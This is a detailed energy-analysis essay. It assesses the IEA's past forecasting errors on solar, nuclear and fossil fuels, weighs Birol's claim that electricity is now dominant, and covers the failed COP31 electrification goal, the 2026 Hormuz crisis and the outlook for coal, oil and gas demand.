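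A modeller who underestimates construction will also overestimate the future cost of panels, and that high cost is then a reason to forecast little construction. A common rule of thumb is that panel costs fall by 20% each time world capacity doubles. By that rule, growth from 15 GW in 2008 to the projected 197 GW in 2025, or 3.7 doublings, would cut costs by 56%. Growth to 2,750 GW, or 7.5 doublings, would cut them by 81%.

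The scenarios also left out policies that governments had not yet adopted, and the agency was cautious even about announced ones. In 2015 it assumed that China would reach its 2020 wind power target two years late and its hydropower target seven years late, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA World Energy Outlook sees radical shifts despite conservatism*.

Policy can't be the whole explanation, though. The 2015 edition's 450 Scenario, in which governments did enough to limit warming to 2C, had 1,519 GW of solar in 2040. The world passed that in 2023 with much weaker policies. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of outlooks since 1993 that found even the most progressive scenarios underestimated solar. Raimi and colleagues found that wind, by contrast, had roughly kept pace with the 450 scenarios of 2012 and 2015.

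### Whether a scenario is a forecast

The IEA replies that it was not making predictions. According to Evans and Viisainen, the agency warned in its 2024 outlook that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast" and described them as an aid to decisions.

This defence is fair when governments change policy after a forecast is published. The 2015 edition came out just before the Paris climate agreement and could not have included the subsidies and targets that came later. The defence is weak for an interest rate that was too high or a projected market that stopped growing for no stated reason, because those are claims about how the world works under given policies, and they can be wrong. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) notes that the agency described its model as "designed to replicate how energy markets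 function". A critic quoted there complains that outsiders could not inspect the model, which makes it hard to establish how much each assumption contributed.

The agency also publishes market reports that it does call forecasts, and they had the same bias. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* examined the reports from 2013 to 2016. After a record 153 GW of renewables was added in 2015, the agency forecast that additions would fall to 148 GW in 2016, 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018, but they rose. Christian Breyer, a professor of solar economy in Finland, told Carbon Brief that the agency had wrongly assumed a flat market for 20 years.

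Officials don't always distinguish scenarios from forecasts either. In the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020 shows how the response to the Covid crisis* (2020), Birol said, "I see solar becoming the new king of the world's electricity markets," but added that this was based on current policies. At the press conference, according to ASCE, he said solar already was the new king. His 12,000 GW figure came with no scenario, at least in the published reports, so it is reasonable to judge it as a forecast.

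### Where the IEA expected too much

In 2010 the agency expected nuclear capacity to grow by 164 GW between 2008 and 2025, but it grew by about 25 GW. The Fukushima accident, which no modeller could have foreseen, happened four months after publication and led Japan to shut its reactors and Germany to speed up its exit from nuclear power. But the 2015 edition, written after the accident, still forecast 90 GW of growth from 2013 to 2025, and nearly three-quarters of that did not happen.

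The IEA also overestimated the growth of concentrating solar power, in which mirrors focus sunlight to make steam for a turbine. In 2010 it projected 91 GW of these plants for 2035, but five years later it had cut that to 48 GW. Cheap solar panels, whose growth the IEA had underestimated, had taken much of the market.

In 2012 the IEA spoke of a "golden age" for gas, which Evans and Viisainen say ended early because of high prices in the global energy crisis. By contrast, the IEA underestimated how quickly oil demand would grow. Its press release for the 2010 outlook, *Recent policy moves a start but much stronger action is needed*, put demand at about 99 million barrels a day in 2035, but the world reached roughly that level a decade early.

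The IEA's forecasts have been most accurate for total electricity generation. Its two projections for 2025, made fifteen and ten years ahead, were both within 4% of the outcome, despite a pandemic and an energy crisis. More recently, the agency has had to raise its projections. In 2024 it raised its projection of electricity demand in 2030 by 5%, or 1,700 TWh, from the previous year's figure. Raimi and colleagues found that the IEA's central projection of generation in 2050 rose by 16.5% between the 2022 and 2025 editions.

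### The criticism from Washington and oil producers

Renewable energy advocates accused the IEA of favouring fossil fuels, but others later accused it of underestimating future demand for them. In its 2023 outlook, the IEA projected that demand for coal, oil and gas would each peak before 2030. Republican senators in the United States called this unrealistic in 2024 and said the agency was neglecting energy security, its original job. OPEC, whose members depend on oil sales, has argued that talk of a peak discourages investment in supplies the world will need. OPEC's reference scenario is one of only two in the comparison by Raimi and colleagues in which Chinese oil demand does not fall by 2050.

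Coal is the critics' best evidence. Raimi and colleagues at the American research institute Resources for the Future found that world coal demand had grown by 3.2% a year since 2020 and reached a record in 2024, although earlier projections showed it declining. They ask whether global projections have a "climate optimism bias". In 2024, when the IEA raised its projection of electricity demand, it also had to raise its projection of coal power in 2030 by nearly 900 TWh.

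Politics can change a projection greatly, as happened with US coal. Over ten years, the IEA's projections of US coal-fired generation in 2035 ranged from 1,740 TWh to 29 TWh. The low figure assumed that pollution rules and planned closures would go ahead, but the Trump administration has since reversed many of them. This is the opposite of the problem with the solar forecasts, because here the modellers relied on policies that did not last.

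The wider charge is harder to judge because most of the agency's peak dates for oil and gas are still in the future. Coal-fired generation did fall in 2025, but one year is too short to establish a trend. At the launch of the 2024 outlook, Birol said that new data and the projections of several large oil companies had confirmed the agency's view of oil demand. When the IEA combined slower electric car sales with other changes that would raise fossil fuel use, its projected oil demand still peaked by 2035.

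The agency answers the complaint about its mission by saying that energy security now includes electricity supply, extreme weather and clean-technology supply chains, as well as oil and gas. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 gave both sides an argument, because it showed how much the world still needs oil and gave importing countries a reason to use less.

### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

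The CPS, which the IEA brought back in 2025, matches much of what the critics wanted. In the comparison by Raimi and colleagues, coal power falls by 21% by 2050 in the CPS, less than in the scenarios from ExxonMobil and OPEC. The CPS is also the only scenario with comparable data in which transport uses substantially more oil than today.

The 2015 edition also had a CPS, which offers a check on how well such a scenario performs. The CPS figures here are midpoints between its values for 2020 and 2030.

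| In 2025, as projected in 2015 | CPS | New Policies Scenario | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels (GW) | 465 | 560 | 2,750 |
| Wind (GW) | 723 | 844 | 1,250 |
| Coal (GW) | 2,403 | 2,161 | 2,200 |
| Generation (TWh) | 31,770 | 30,090 | 31,100 |

The CPS was slightly more accurate about how much electricity the world would generate, but less accurate about the mix of plants that would generate it. This is a reason to take its current demand figures seriously and to doubt its flat projection for solar.

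After the IEA revived the scenario, the United States still threatened to leave the agency, but the two continue to work together on oil. *IEA speeds up oil stock release to curb global fuel prices* (Merino, 2026) reports that, in response to American pressure, the IEA agreed on 15 October 2026 to speed up the release of the last 100 million barrels of emergency stocks that its members had promised in March.

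The agency kept the net-zero scenario in the outlook it published that November. The United States was still a member then, and the dispute was unresolved.

### The likely error in the 12,000 GW figure

The world won't beat Birol's figure by the same proportion as it beat the 2015 projection, which would mean adding more than 30,000 GW by 2035. Yearly solar installations rose about twelvefold between 2015 and 2025. Another twelvefold rise would mean more than 7,000 GW a year, and the panels installed each year would generate over a quarter of the electricity the world now uses.

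Birol's figure already corrects for some of the IEA's past pessimism, so adding a large correction would partly count it twice. The IEA's latest five-year forecast again has solar additions averaging about their current level, a pattern that often proved too low in earlier forecasts. His 12,000 GW requires construction to rise well above that level in the early 2030s. It is also higher than the CPS appears to support.

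Solar could still exceed the estimate. If it beat the 6,500 GW in the STEPS mix by 30%, the total would rise by about 2,000 GW. The world would then install 845 GW of solar a year, which existing factories could supply. Batteries could add more, since the IEA has underestimated them too. In 2022 it expected 1,296 GW of storage in 2050, and two years later it expected 1,630 GW in 2030.

The main downside risks are a lasting slowdown in Chinese construction, which could cut the total by about 900 GW, and battery additions that stay near 135 GW a year, which would cut it by 1,250 GW. Together they would reduce the total to just under 10,000 GW, so a range of 10,000–14,000 GW seems reasonable. The IEA's forecasting record makes the upper half of that range more likely, but only moderately, because the fall in Chinese installations in 2026 can be traced to the new pricing rules.

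The nuclear part of the forecast is more likely to be too high. If three-quarters of the expected 140 GW were not added, as happened with the 2015 projection, the 12,000 GW total would hardly change, but annual electricity generation would fall short by more than 700 TWh. Replacing that would take about 700 GW of solar panels, which would not generate at night.

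## Whether electricity is the dominant source of energy

Electricity is not yet the dominant source of energy if that means supplying the most. It provides about 23% of final energy, compared with about a third for oil. It does lead in growth and investment, and its share of useful energy is larger than its share of final energy. Birol is probably right about the shift toward electricity, but he describes it as complete too soon.

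| Measure | Electricity's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final energy | 21–23% | published figures |
| Primary energy used to generate it | about 35% | estimate |
| Useful energy | 34–43% | estimate |
| Growth in energy use, 2025 | half to two-thirds | estimate |
| Energy investment | about half | published figure |

### How the claim changed

Birol's wording has become bolder each year. In October 2024 he said the world was "moving at speed into the Age of Electricity", according to Axios' *Get ready for the "age of electricity"*. He added that it would increasingly depend on clean sources. A year later he said the age had "already arrived" (Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025)). In October 2026 he repeated in an interview that it was here (Bloj (2026), *Le nouvel ordre énergétique mondial*). At COP31 in November he went further and said the world had left the age of coal,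 oil and gas.

The data changed much less. If electricity use grows by 3% a year and final energy by 1.3%, electricity's share rises by about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it gained about one point between the first of these statements and the last.

"Age" is a loose term, and Birol has some precedent for using it early. People commonly call the 20th century the age of oil, although oil never supplied half of the world's energy, even at its peak share in the 1970s, and coal consumption kept growing throughout the century. By that standard, an age of electricity could begin well before electricity reaches 50%, but it would not mean that people were burning less oil or coal.

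### Why the published shares differ

Climate Adaptation Platform's *World Energy Outlook 2025 Tackles Energy Demands and Fixes* repeats the IEA's figure of 21% for electricity's share of final energy. REN21, a renewable energy policy network, gives 23% for 2025, as does the IEA's special report on electrification. bdnews24.com's "about a quarter" looks like 23% rounded up.

One year's growth accounts for less than half a percentage point of the gap between 21% and 23%. The rest probably comes from oil and gas that factories turn into plastics and fertiliser instead of burning. Only some statistics include these feedstocks in final consumption. If feedstocks make up 9% of the total that includes them, 21% of that total equals 23% of the total without them.

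If electricity supplies 23% of final energy, the 28,600 TWh that the world used in 2025 implies a total of about 124,000 TWh. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* puts oil at 29.6% of world energy consumption in 2025. World primary energy is roughly 180,000 TWh, so that is about 53,000 TWh of oil. If a quarter of it goes to refineries, power stations and feedstocks, users still burn about 40,000 TWh, or 32% of final energy.

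Electricity is therefore second to oil. If oil use stayed flat and electricity use grew by 3.6% a year, electricity would overtake oil in about 2035. At the same growth rate, and with total final energy use growing by 1% a year, electricity would not supply more than half of the total until the mid-2050s.

Birol also uses a broader measure, with Power Magazine quoting him as saying that electricity "supplies energy to more than 40% of the global economy". Das reports that the special report raises this to nearly half. The figure adds up the economic output of activities that run on electricity, such as finance and digital services. It shows how much damage a power cut can do, but it is a poor measure of energy supply because these activities may also depend on other fuels. A bank needs electricity for its computers, but its staff may drive to work and its office may have a gas boiler.

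### What power stations burn

Electricity is an energy carrier that power stations produce from sources such as oil, coal, sunlight and uranium. Calling it the dominant "source" is therefore imprecise, and hides how much of it comes from the fuels it is supposed to have replaced.

DevelopmentAid's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* puts renewables at 33% of electricity generation in 2025, almost level with coal. According to the AEA, renewables and nuclear together supplied 42%, which leaves 58% for fossil fuels.

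| Source | Share of world generation, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Renewables | 33% |
| Coal | about 33% |
| Gas and oil | about 25% |
| Nuclear | 9% |

Electricity makes up 23% of the world's final energy, so by these shares, about 13% of final energy is electricity from fossil fuels and about 10% is electricity from renewables and nuclear.

The IEA expects renewables to overtake coal in 2026, while REGlobal reports that coal will remain the largest single source of electricity in 2030. Both can be true because "renewables" combines hydropower, wind, solar and several smaller sources, none of which generates as much as coal on its own.

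Electricity's share of primary energy depends on how it is generated and on an accounting rule. The IEA counts all the energy in the coal or gas that a power station burns, though most of it is lost as heat. For nuclear plants it counts the reactor's heat, about three times the electricity produced, and for solar, wind and hydropower it counts only the electricity. The world generated about 31,000 TWh of electricity in 2025. If fossil-fuel plants were 40% efficient, this took some 64,000 TWh of primary energy, or 35% of the world's total. Renewable and nuclear power made up only about ten of those 35 percentage points.

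### The same journey in a petrol and an electric car

Comparing a petrol car with an electric car shows why the measures give different results. Suppose each needs 14.4 kWh of mechanical energy to travel 100 km. At the 25% efficiency assumed earlier, the petrol car burns 57.6 kWh of petrol, or about six and a half litres. At 80%, the electric car takes 18 kWh from the socket.

We can find the primary energy by assuming that oil companies lose 10% of the crude between the well and the pump, that the grid adds 8% to the electricity needed, and that fossil-fuel plants are 40% efficient.

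| Energy for 100 km (kWh) | Petrol car | Electric car, coal power | Electric car, 2025 world mix | Electric car, solar power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Final | 57.6 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Primary | 64 | 49 | 40 | 19 |
| Fossil fuel | 64 | 49 | 28 | 0 |

If a town had one electric car and one petrol car, each driven the same distance, electricity would do half of the driving but make up only 24% of the final energy. Electricity would account for 38% of the primary energy if it came from the 2025 world mix, but only 23% if it came from solar power, because solar generation loses no energy from burning fuel. Electricity's share of primary energy can therefore fall as power stations become cleaner, which makes it a bad test of Birol's claim.

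If the second driver also bought an electric car, then for every 100 km driven, electricity use would rise by 18 kWh and the town's final energy use would fall by about 40 kWh. Growth in electricity use would then exceed growth in total energy use, which would be negative.

Even on coal power, the electric car uses about a quarter less fossil fuel than the petrol car under these assumptions, because its motor is more efficient. But replacing an efficient gas boiler with a plain electric heater saves less fuel, or none. A gas boiler that is 90% efficient burns 1.1 kWh of gas for each kWh of heat, whereas a heater on coal power needs about 2.7 kWh of coal. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity reduces this to 0.9 kWh of coal.

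Evans reports that some commentators see the 2026 outlook's attention to useful energy as a major breakthrough. Accounts of the outlook don't give electricity's share of useful energy, but it can be roughly estimated. By the earlier estimate, air conditioners provide 8,700 TWh of cooling from 2,900 TWh of electricity. If the other 25,700 TWh of electricity is used at 80% efficiency, it provides about 20,600 TWh of useful energy. Fuels make up the remaining 96,000 TWh of final energy. If users get half of that as heat or motion, electricity's share of useful energy is about 38%. The share is 43% if fuels are 40% efficient and 34% if they are 60% efficient.

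Useful energy is the fairest test because it comes closest to what people want from energy. It is also the hardest to measure, since nobody meters the heat in a room or the motion of a truck. Counting one unit of electricity for an air conditioner as only one unit of cooling is enough to lower electricity's share from 38% to 33%.

### Growth and investment

Electricity looks strongest in the growth figures. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and other organisations that supports cutting emissions, reports in its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) that electricity demand grew 3% in 2025 and energy supply grew about 1%. Electricity makes up 23% of final energy, so a 3% increase adds about 0.7 percentage points to final energy growth. If final energy grew by between 1% and 1.3%, electricity accounted for between half and two-thirds of that growth.

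Comparisons of growth rates can exaggerate this lead, because when total energy demand hardly grows, even modest growth in electricity is many times as fast. Axios reports that electricity use grew twice as fast as total energy demand over the past decade, and that the 2024 outlook expected it to grow six times as fast from 2023 to 2035. The higher ratio does not mean that electricity growth was about to triple. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* gives a ratio of at least 2.5 for the rest of this decade.

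The figures for clean energy's share of demand growth are also hard to compare. The Energy Transitions Commission finds that clean electricity met only about 40% of new energy demand in 2025, while *After the Buildout*, by the blogger orestisdel, cites an IEA figure of nearly 60% for all low-emissions sources. The IEA's category is broader, since it can include biofuels and other renewable heat, and the two organisations may count nuclear energy differently. The IEA reports that solar power alone met over a quarter of the growth, more than any other source.

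Energymagz reports that electricity generation and the electrification of end uses, such as vehicles and heating, receive about half of the world's energy investment. This is good evidence of what companies expect to sell. But investment figures favour electricity, because they include nearly the whole cost of solar and wind power and leave out much of the cost of oil, which comes later, when drivers buy fuel.

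Spending on the energy itself, however, is higher for oil than for electricity at $117 a barrel, the oil price Birol cited to Bloj. At that price, 100 million barrels a day cost about $4.3 trillion a year, compared with about $2.9 trillion for all electricity at an assumed average of $100 per megawatt-hour. At $70 a barrel, the oil would cost about $2.6 trillion, so which one costs more depends on an oil price that the war in the Middle East has pushed up.

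Another of the agency's comparisons is weaker. Argus Media reports that the IEA estimated investment in data centres would reach $580 billion in 2025, compared with $540 billion for oil supply. But much of the data-centre money buys computers, which use energy rather than supply it.

### The case for an age of electricity

The IEA's best argument is that today's growth and investment determine what equipment will be in use later. Old cars stay on the road for so long that the electricity electric cars use now is a poor guide to transport in 2040. Boilers, furnaces and power stations are also replaced slowly. If most new equipment is electric, electricity's share of energy use will keep rising even without further government action.

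The disruption of oil and gas supplies through the Strait of Hormuz has added a security motive for electrification. An importing country that builds solar parks and buys electric cars needs less imported fuel every year afterwards. Birol told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification, and Das reports that 25 countries have announced new electrification policies since February 2026. Policy announcements are weaker evidence of electrification than sales, and Boshell (2026), in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?*, finds that the crisis has sped up clean electrification in some countries but increased reliance on fossil fuels in others.

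*The Age of Power* (2026), by Daan Walter and colleagues for Ember, a think tank that promotes clean electricity, makes the broader economic argument that digital and electric technology now improve together because both use chips, batteries, power electronics, motors and sensors. It estimates that the cost of this group of components has fallen by 99%. Each new use, such as electric cars, increases production of the components, which lowers costs for the next use, such as grid batteries or robots. Oil and gas companies have also improved their methods, but they have to find and extract new fuel for every journey.

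Walter and colleagues also find that 97% of people live in countries whose solar and wind potential is more than ten times their electricity demand, so few countries would run out of sites. The figure doesn't cover the cost of grids, storage or finance, which now hold construction back. Their estimate that transport and household energy costs can fall by 70–80% assumes that people adopt electric and digital technology together.

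This case supports a forecast that electricity will become dominant but doesn't establish that it already has. IRENA strongly favours electrification, yet in its 1.5C scenario, as described in COP30's *Energy transition*, electricity becomes the dominant energy carrier only by 2050, when it exceeds half of final energy. Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report* describes a projection in which world electricity use nearly doubles by 2050. If it doubled from the 2025 level and final energy stayed flat, electricity's share would be 46%.

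### The argument that new energy adds to old

Several historians and analysts reject the idea of successive energy ages. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, in *More and More and More* (2024), argues that new sources have usually increased the use of old ones. Coal miners, for example, needed huge amounts of timber to hold up the tunnels. Oil then required steel for wells, pipelines and cars, and steelmakers used coal. In Fressoz's view, dividing history into ages of wood, coal and oil mistakes a fall in a source's share of energy use for a fall in the amount used.

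Daniel Yergin, a historian of the oil industry, makes a similar argument with Peter Orszag and Atul Arya in *The Troubled Energy Transition* (2025). They call the present change "energy addition" and point out that fossil fuels' share of world energy has fallen only from about 85% in 1990 to about 80%. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil has long stressed that energy systems change slowly, and estimates that coal took around 60 years to rise from 5% of world energy to half. Solar and wind supplied about 3% of primary energy in 2025 by the IEA's accounting, or 7% if each unit of their electricity is counted as the fuel a power station would have burned to generate it.

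Recent data fit the argument. In 2024, the world installed a record amount of renewable capacity and used record amounts of oil, gas and coal, according to the IEA. Use of all three fuels grew again in 2025, gas by 1.0%, oil by 0.6% and coal by 0.4%, Bayern Innovativ reports. Carbon dioxide emissions from electricity rose by 20% between 2010 and 2023 because clean generation had not kept up with demand, according to IEA data cited by Axios. Electricity and fossil fuel use have also often grown in the same place. Since 2010, China has accounted for half of the world's growth in oil and gas demand and more than half of its growth in electricity demand (Fortune, 2025).

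Total energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, while demand for fossil fuels grew by about 0.65%. At those rates, the fossil fuel share of demand would fall by half a percentage point a year and would take decades to drop from 80% to 50%.

Supporters of the electric age can reply that clean energy will start to replace fossil fuels once its supply grows faster than total energy demand. In 2025, demand grew by 1.3%, and low-emissions sources contributed nearly 0.8 percentage points of that growth. If their contribution rose by two-thirds, or if demand growth slowed to less than 0.8%, fossil fuel use would fall. In electricity generation, clean supply grew faster than demand in 2025. The IEA also found that electric vehicles held back demand for road fuels that year and that renewables reduced the amount of coal burned in Chinese power stations.

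The 80% figure also overstates how much energy clean sources have to supply. In the car example, 18 kWh of electricity replaces 57.6 kWh of petrol. Coal power stations waste more than half of the energy in their fuel, and a solar park that replaces one doesn't have to supply that wasted energy.

Fressoz's point about materials is stronger. Factories use coal power to make many of the world's solar panels, and wind turbines need steel and concrete. But within a year or two, a panel typically generates as much energy as it took to make, and it then works for decades, so the fuel used to make it is small compared with the fuel it can displace. Whether panels displace fuel or only add to the energy supply depends on how fast demand grows.

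The evidence to 2025 supports Fressoz and Yergin on the world total, because electricity's growth has slowed the growth of fossil fuel use but not reversed it. The history they cite is weaker evidence about the future, because timber and coal did different jobs in a mine, whereas a driver who buys an electric car usually stops buying petrol. Birol's statement that the world has left the age of coal, oil and gas is still premature by any measure of quantity.

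### The goal of 35% by 2035

Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister who presided over COP31, proposed this goal for electricity's share of final energy at preparatory talks in Bonn in June 2026, according to *STATEMENT*, from the research organisation World Resources Institute. Early government backers included Brazil, Canada, Ethiopia, the Philippines, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the European Commission, and Turkey and Australia, which led the summit together (NRDC's *Electrification Is Having Its Climate Moment. Can the World Deliver?*). The IEA and IRENA also supported it.

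Turkey and Australia asked the IEA to work out how to reach the goal, and the agency published its *Special Report on Electrification* in September. Das's account gives two versions of the main finding. According to the text, technologies that are already cost-effective could raise electricity's share to around 33%, within reach of the goal, but the summary rounds this up to about 35%. This two-point gap is as large as the difference between the published figures for electricity's share today. In the report, the IEA was testing a target that governments had already chosen.

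For electricity to reach 35% of final energy use by 2035, its share would have to rise by 1.2 percentage points a year, about three times the recent pace. If final energy use stayed flat, this would require about 43,500 TWh of electricity in 2035, an increase of 14,900 TWh. The IEA's main scenarios project an increase of 10,000 TWh, which would bring the share to 31% if final energy use stayed flat, or 28% if it grew by 1% a year.

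On the mix estimated earlier, the 12,000 GW in Birol's forecast would deliver about 14,800 TWh to users after grid losses, almost enough to supply the increase. If the output were used that way, hardly any would be left to replace electricity from existing coal and gas plants. Reaching the goal while also cutting fossil generation would take more than 12,000 GW, unless final energy use fell as people switched to more efficient electric equipment.

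The 35% goal is for electricity's share of energy use and doesn't specify how the electricity is generated, so a country could move towards it by building coal plants. In IRENA's 1.5C scenario, electricity also reaches 35% in 2035, but fossil fuels' share falls from 80% to around 50%.

A first group of countries endorsed the pledge at the summit on 11 November, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). Australia called itself an "early and enthusiastic" signatory (Evans, in *COP31* (2026)). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries eventually signed the pledge, which was voluntary and outside the formal negotiations.

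India refused, citing economic concerns and calling for more climate finance for developing countries, Das reports in *COP30 fossil fuel roadmap calls for national transition plans*. Roychowdhury, in *The 35-by-35 electrification pledge at COP31 is a leapfrog opportunity*, supports electrification but warns that without money and technology the pledge could become an "unfunded ambition". Countries' needs are very unequal. People in sub-Saharan Africa use an average of about 200 kWh of electricity a year, compared with around 7,000 kWh in China and the advanced economies, and about 730 million people worldwide have no electricity.

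According to Das in *COP31*, the final draft of the main agreement, the Antalya pact, still included the goal despite India's refusal, but contained no explicit commitment to move away from fossil fuels. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours. Carbon Brief attributes the failure to the lack of clear language on curbing fossil fuels and increasing climate finance.

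The summit therefore failed to adopt the electrification goal, because the goal was part of a larger text that some of its supporters would not accept. COP31 closed on 22 November without an overarching agreement (Das, in *COP31 ends with no major deal*). It was the first climate summit since 2009 to fail on its main text, according to Shales (2026) in *After the COP31 Collapse, the ETC Pins Hopes on Coalitions*. The voluntary pledge still stands, but it doesn't bind India or any other country that declined to sign.

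## The outlook for coal, oil and gas

In the IEA's STEPS, the world uses about as much oil in 2035 as it does today. Coal use peaks before 2030 and then falls slowly, while gas use grows until about 2035. The Iran war made oil and gas scarce and expensive in 2026 but has hardly changed these projections. A steeper decline would require governments to do more than they have planned.

### The Hormuz crisis

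The Strait of Hormuz is a narrow channel between Iran and Oman. Before war broke out at the end of February 2026, tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day (mb/d) through it, roughly a fifth of what the world uses. They also carried almost a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. Traffic through the strait nearly stopped after the war began.

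By mid-November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas from the Gulf, according to *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The oil loss averages 10.6 million barrels a day over about 264 days, or around a tenth of world consumption. The gas loss is about 1.4% of the world's yearly gas consumption but about a tenth of yearly LNG trade.

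Oil consumption has fallen much less than Gulf supply. In June the IEA expected world demand to drop by 1.1 mb/d in 2026, according to World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026). That is about 400 million barrels over the year, a seventh of the lost Gulf supply. Importers covered most of the rest from stocks and other producers. The agency has since lowered its demand forecast at least twice, in August (Argus Media, *IEA sees greater oil demand fall in 2026*, 2026) and in October. ABC News' *Energy agency lowers world oil demand forecast for the year* (2026) attributes the October cut to high fuel prices, limited supplies and a worsening economy.

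Oil cost a little over $90 a barrel in late November, down from the $117 that Birol cited in October. Blum (2026), in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil*, quotes an analyst who puts Middle Eastern oil exports at nearly 90% of their pre-war level, thanks to American naval escorts and pipelines that bypass the Strait of Hormuz. But Iran and the United States were still attacking each other that week, and the US strategic reserve was at its lowest in 44 years. American producers are pumping a record of at least 14 million barrels a day, but this helps the United States more than Asia, where about 80% of the Middle East's oil exports went before the war.

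Gas markets lost less supply at first because new export plants were opening elsewhere. LNG shipments from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fell by 35 bcm between March and June compared with a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). Producers outside the Gulf, mainly in North America and Africa, added around 27 bcm, so world LNG production fell by only 4%. Prices still rose sharply. In the second quarter, LNG in Asia averaged $17.5 per million British thermal units (MBtu), 45% more than a year before, and the European price rose by 32% to nearly $16.

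China's gas consumption fell by about 4% between March and June, and its LNG imports by 12%. Fertiliser factories in Asia and Europe also cut production, because they make nitrogen fertiliser from gas.

The gas report assumed that the strait would fully reopen in the third quarter, which did not happen. In November, IEA's *Low storage buffers in Europe could prolong global gas market tightness* (2026) warned that the market could stay tight well into 2027. The oil market could ease sooner. Argus Media's *IEA cuts 2026 demand forecast, sees huge 2027 surplus* (2026) reported that the agency's first forecast for 2027 showed a huge surplus. But that forecast dates from June, when the two countries had just reached an interim peace agreement.

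### Demand in the main scenarios

The table combines figures from the two most recent editions of the World Energy Outlook. The STEPS figure for oil in 2035 comes from the 2026 edition. The STEPS figure for oil in 2050 and the CPS figures for oil come from the 2025 edition, as reported in Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). Mixing editions is reasonable because the main scenarios changed little between them.

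| | Recent demand | CPS | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 100 mb/d | 105 mb/d in 2035, 113 mb/d in 2050; no peak | just over 101 mb/d in 2035, about 97 mb/d in 2050; peak around 2030 |
| Gas | about 4,250 bcm | still growing in 2050 | peak around 2035 |
| Coal | about 8.8 billion tonnes | peak before 2030, then a slow decline | peak before 2030, then a faster decline |

The scenarios agree on coal and differ most on oil, with a gap of about 16 mb/d in 2050, which is more than the United States produces today.

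The war has not lowered the STEPS projection for oil in 2035. The 2025 edition had raised it by 1.3 mb/d from the year before, according to S&P Global, and the 2026 figure looks slightly higher again. The 2025 edition also raised its projection for near-term coal use by around 6% and showed gas levelling off at a higher point, Evans reported. Two editions in a row therefore suggest a slower or later decline in fossil fuels, though both still show coal, oil and gas peaking.

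Even in the STEPS, oil use in 2050 is only about 3% below today's. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) describes the reductions in fossil fuel demand as incremental in four of the new outlook's five scenarios. Renewables overtake every other energy source in the early 2040s, according to Evans, but mostly through their own growth rather than a collapse in the others.

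### Coal

Power stations burn about two-thirds of the world's coal, and China uses more than half of the total. Whether coal peaks this decade therefore depends mainly on whether China adds clean electricity faster than its demand grows.

In 2025 China installed roughly 360 GW of solar panels and 124 GW of wind turbines. At the world-average capacity factors used earlier, these would generate about 670 TWh a year. China's electricity demand is growing by about 520 TWh a year, so building at that pace more than covers the growth, and coal plants can run less. But construction slowed after the new pricing rules. If China built 28% less than in 2025, the new solar and wind plants would generate about 480 TWh a year, slightly less than the growth in demand. New nuclear and hydroelectric plants would probably make up the difference, but coal use would then level off instead of falling.

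India is at an earlier stage, and its electricity demand should rise by about 115 TWh a year to 2030. The country added around 45 GW of solar and wind in 2025, which would generate about 80 TWh a year at an average capacity factor of 20%. If coal supplied the other 35 TWh, Indian power stations would burn roughly 25 million tonnes more each year. That is 0.3% of world coal use, so a fairly small decline in China's coal use could offset it.

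Coal use is also growing in Southeast Asia, where the IEA expects it to rise by 4.4% a year to 2030 (Das, 2026, *IEA estimates ASEAN power demand to grow 5.4% annually by 2030*). Five years of that growth would add 24%, or about 120 million tonnes if the region burns 500 million tonnes now. China burns about ten times as much coal as the region, so it would have to cut its use by around 2.5% to offset the increase.

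Industrial Info Resources reports that the wars in the Middle East and Europe help coal in the short term, although coal demand still peaks before 2030 in the IEA's projection. Coal benefits mainly because gas prices are high. If coal costs $120 a tonne and each tonne contains 7 MWh of heat, the fuel for a plant that is 40% efficient costs about $43 per megawatt-hour of electricity. LNG at $17.5 per MBtu costs about $119 per megawatt-hour in a gas plant that is 50% efficient, so a company that owns both kinds of plant will run the coal plant as much as it can.

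In response to the last energy crisis, Asia's energy importers spent more after 2021 on both their own coal and clean power, according to IEA investment data. American utilities also burned more coal in 2025 because gas was expensive. Existing plants can easily cut back on coal when gas gets cheaper, but investment in a new mine or power station is hard to reverse because the owner needs decades of sales to recover the cost.

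### Oil and the electric fleet

Electric vehicles displace the oil that petrol and diesel vehicles would have used to do the same work. A petrol car that uses 6.5 litres per 100 km and travels 12,000 km a year burns 780 litres, or 4.9 barrels. At that rate, the world's 72 million electric cars would displace just under 1 mb/d.

The same estimate can be made from electricity use, which also includes trucks, buses and scooters. In the earlier comparison, a petrol car needed 3.2 times as much energy from the pump as an electric car took from the socket. The ratio is lower for trucks because diesel engines are more efficient, and the table uses an assumed ratio of 2 for all vehicles other than cars and vans. A barrel of petrol contains about 1.4 MWh and a barrel of diesel about 1.6 MWh.

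| | Electricity, 2025 (TWh) | Oil displaced, 2025 (mb/d) | Electricity, 2035 STEPS (TWh) | Oil displaced, 2035 (mb/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans | 163 | 1.0 | 1,020 | 6.4 |
| Other vehicles | 87 | 0.3 | 680 | 2.3 |
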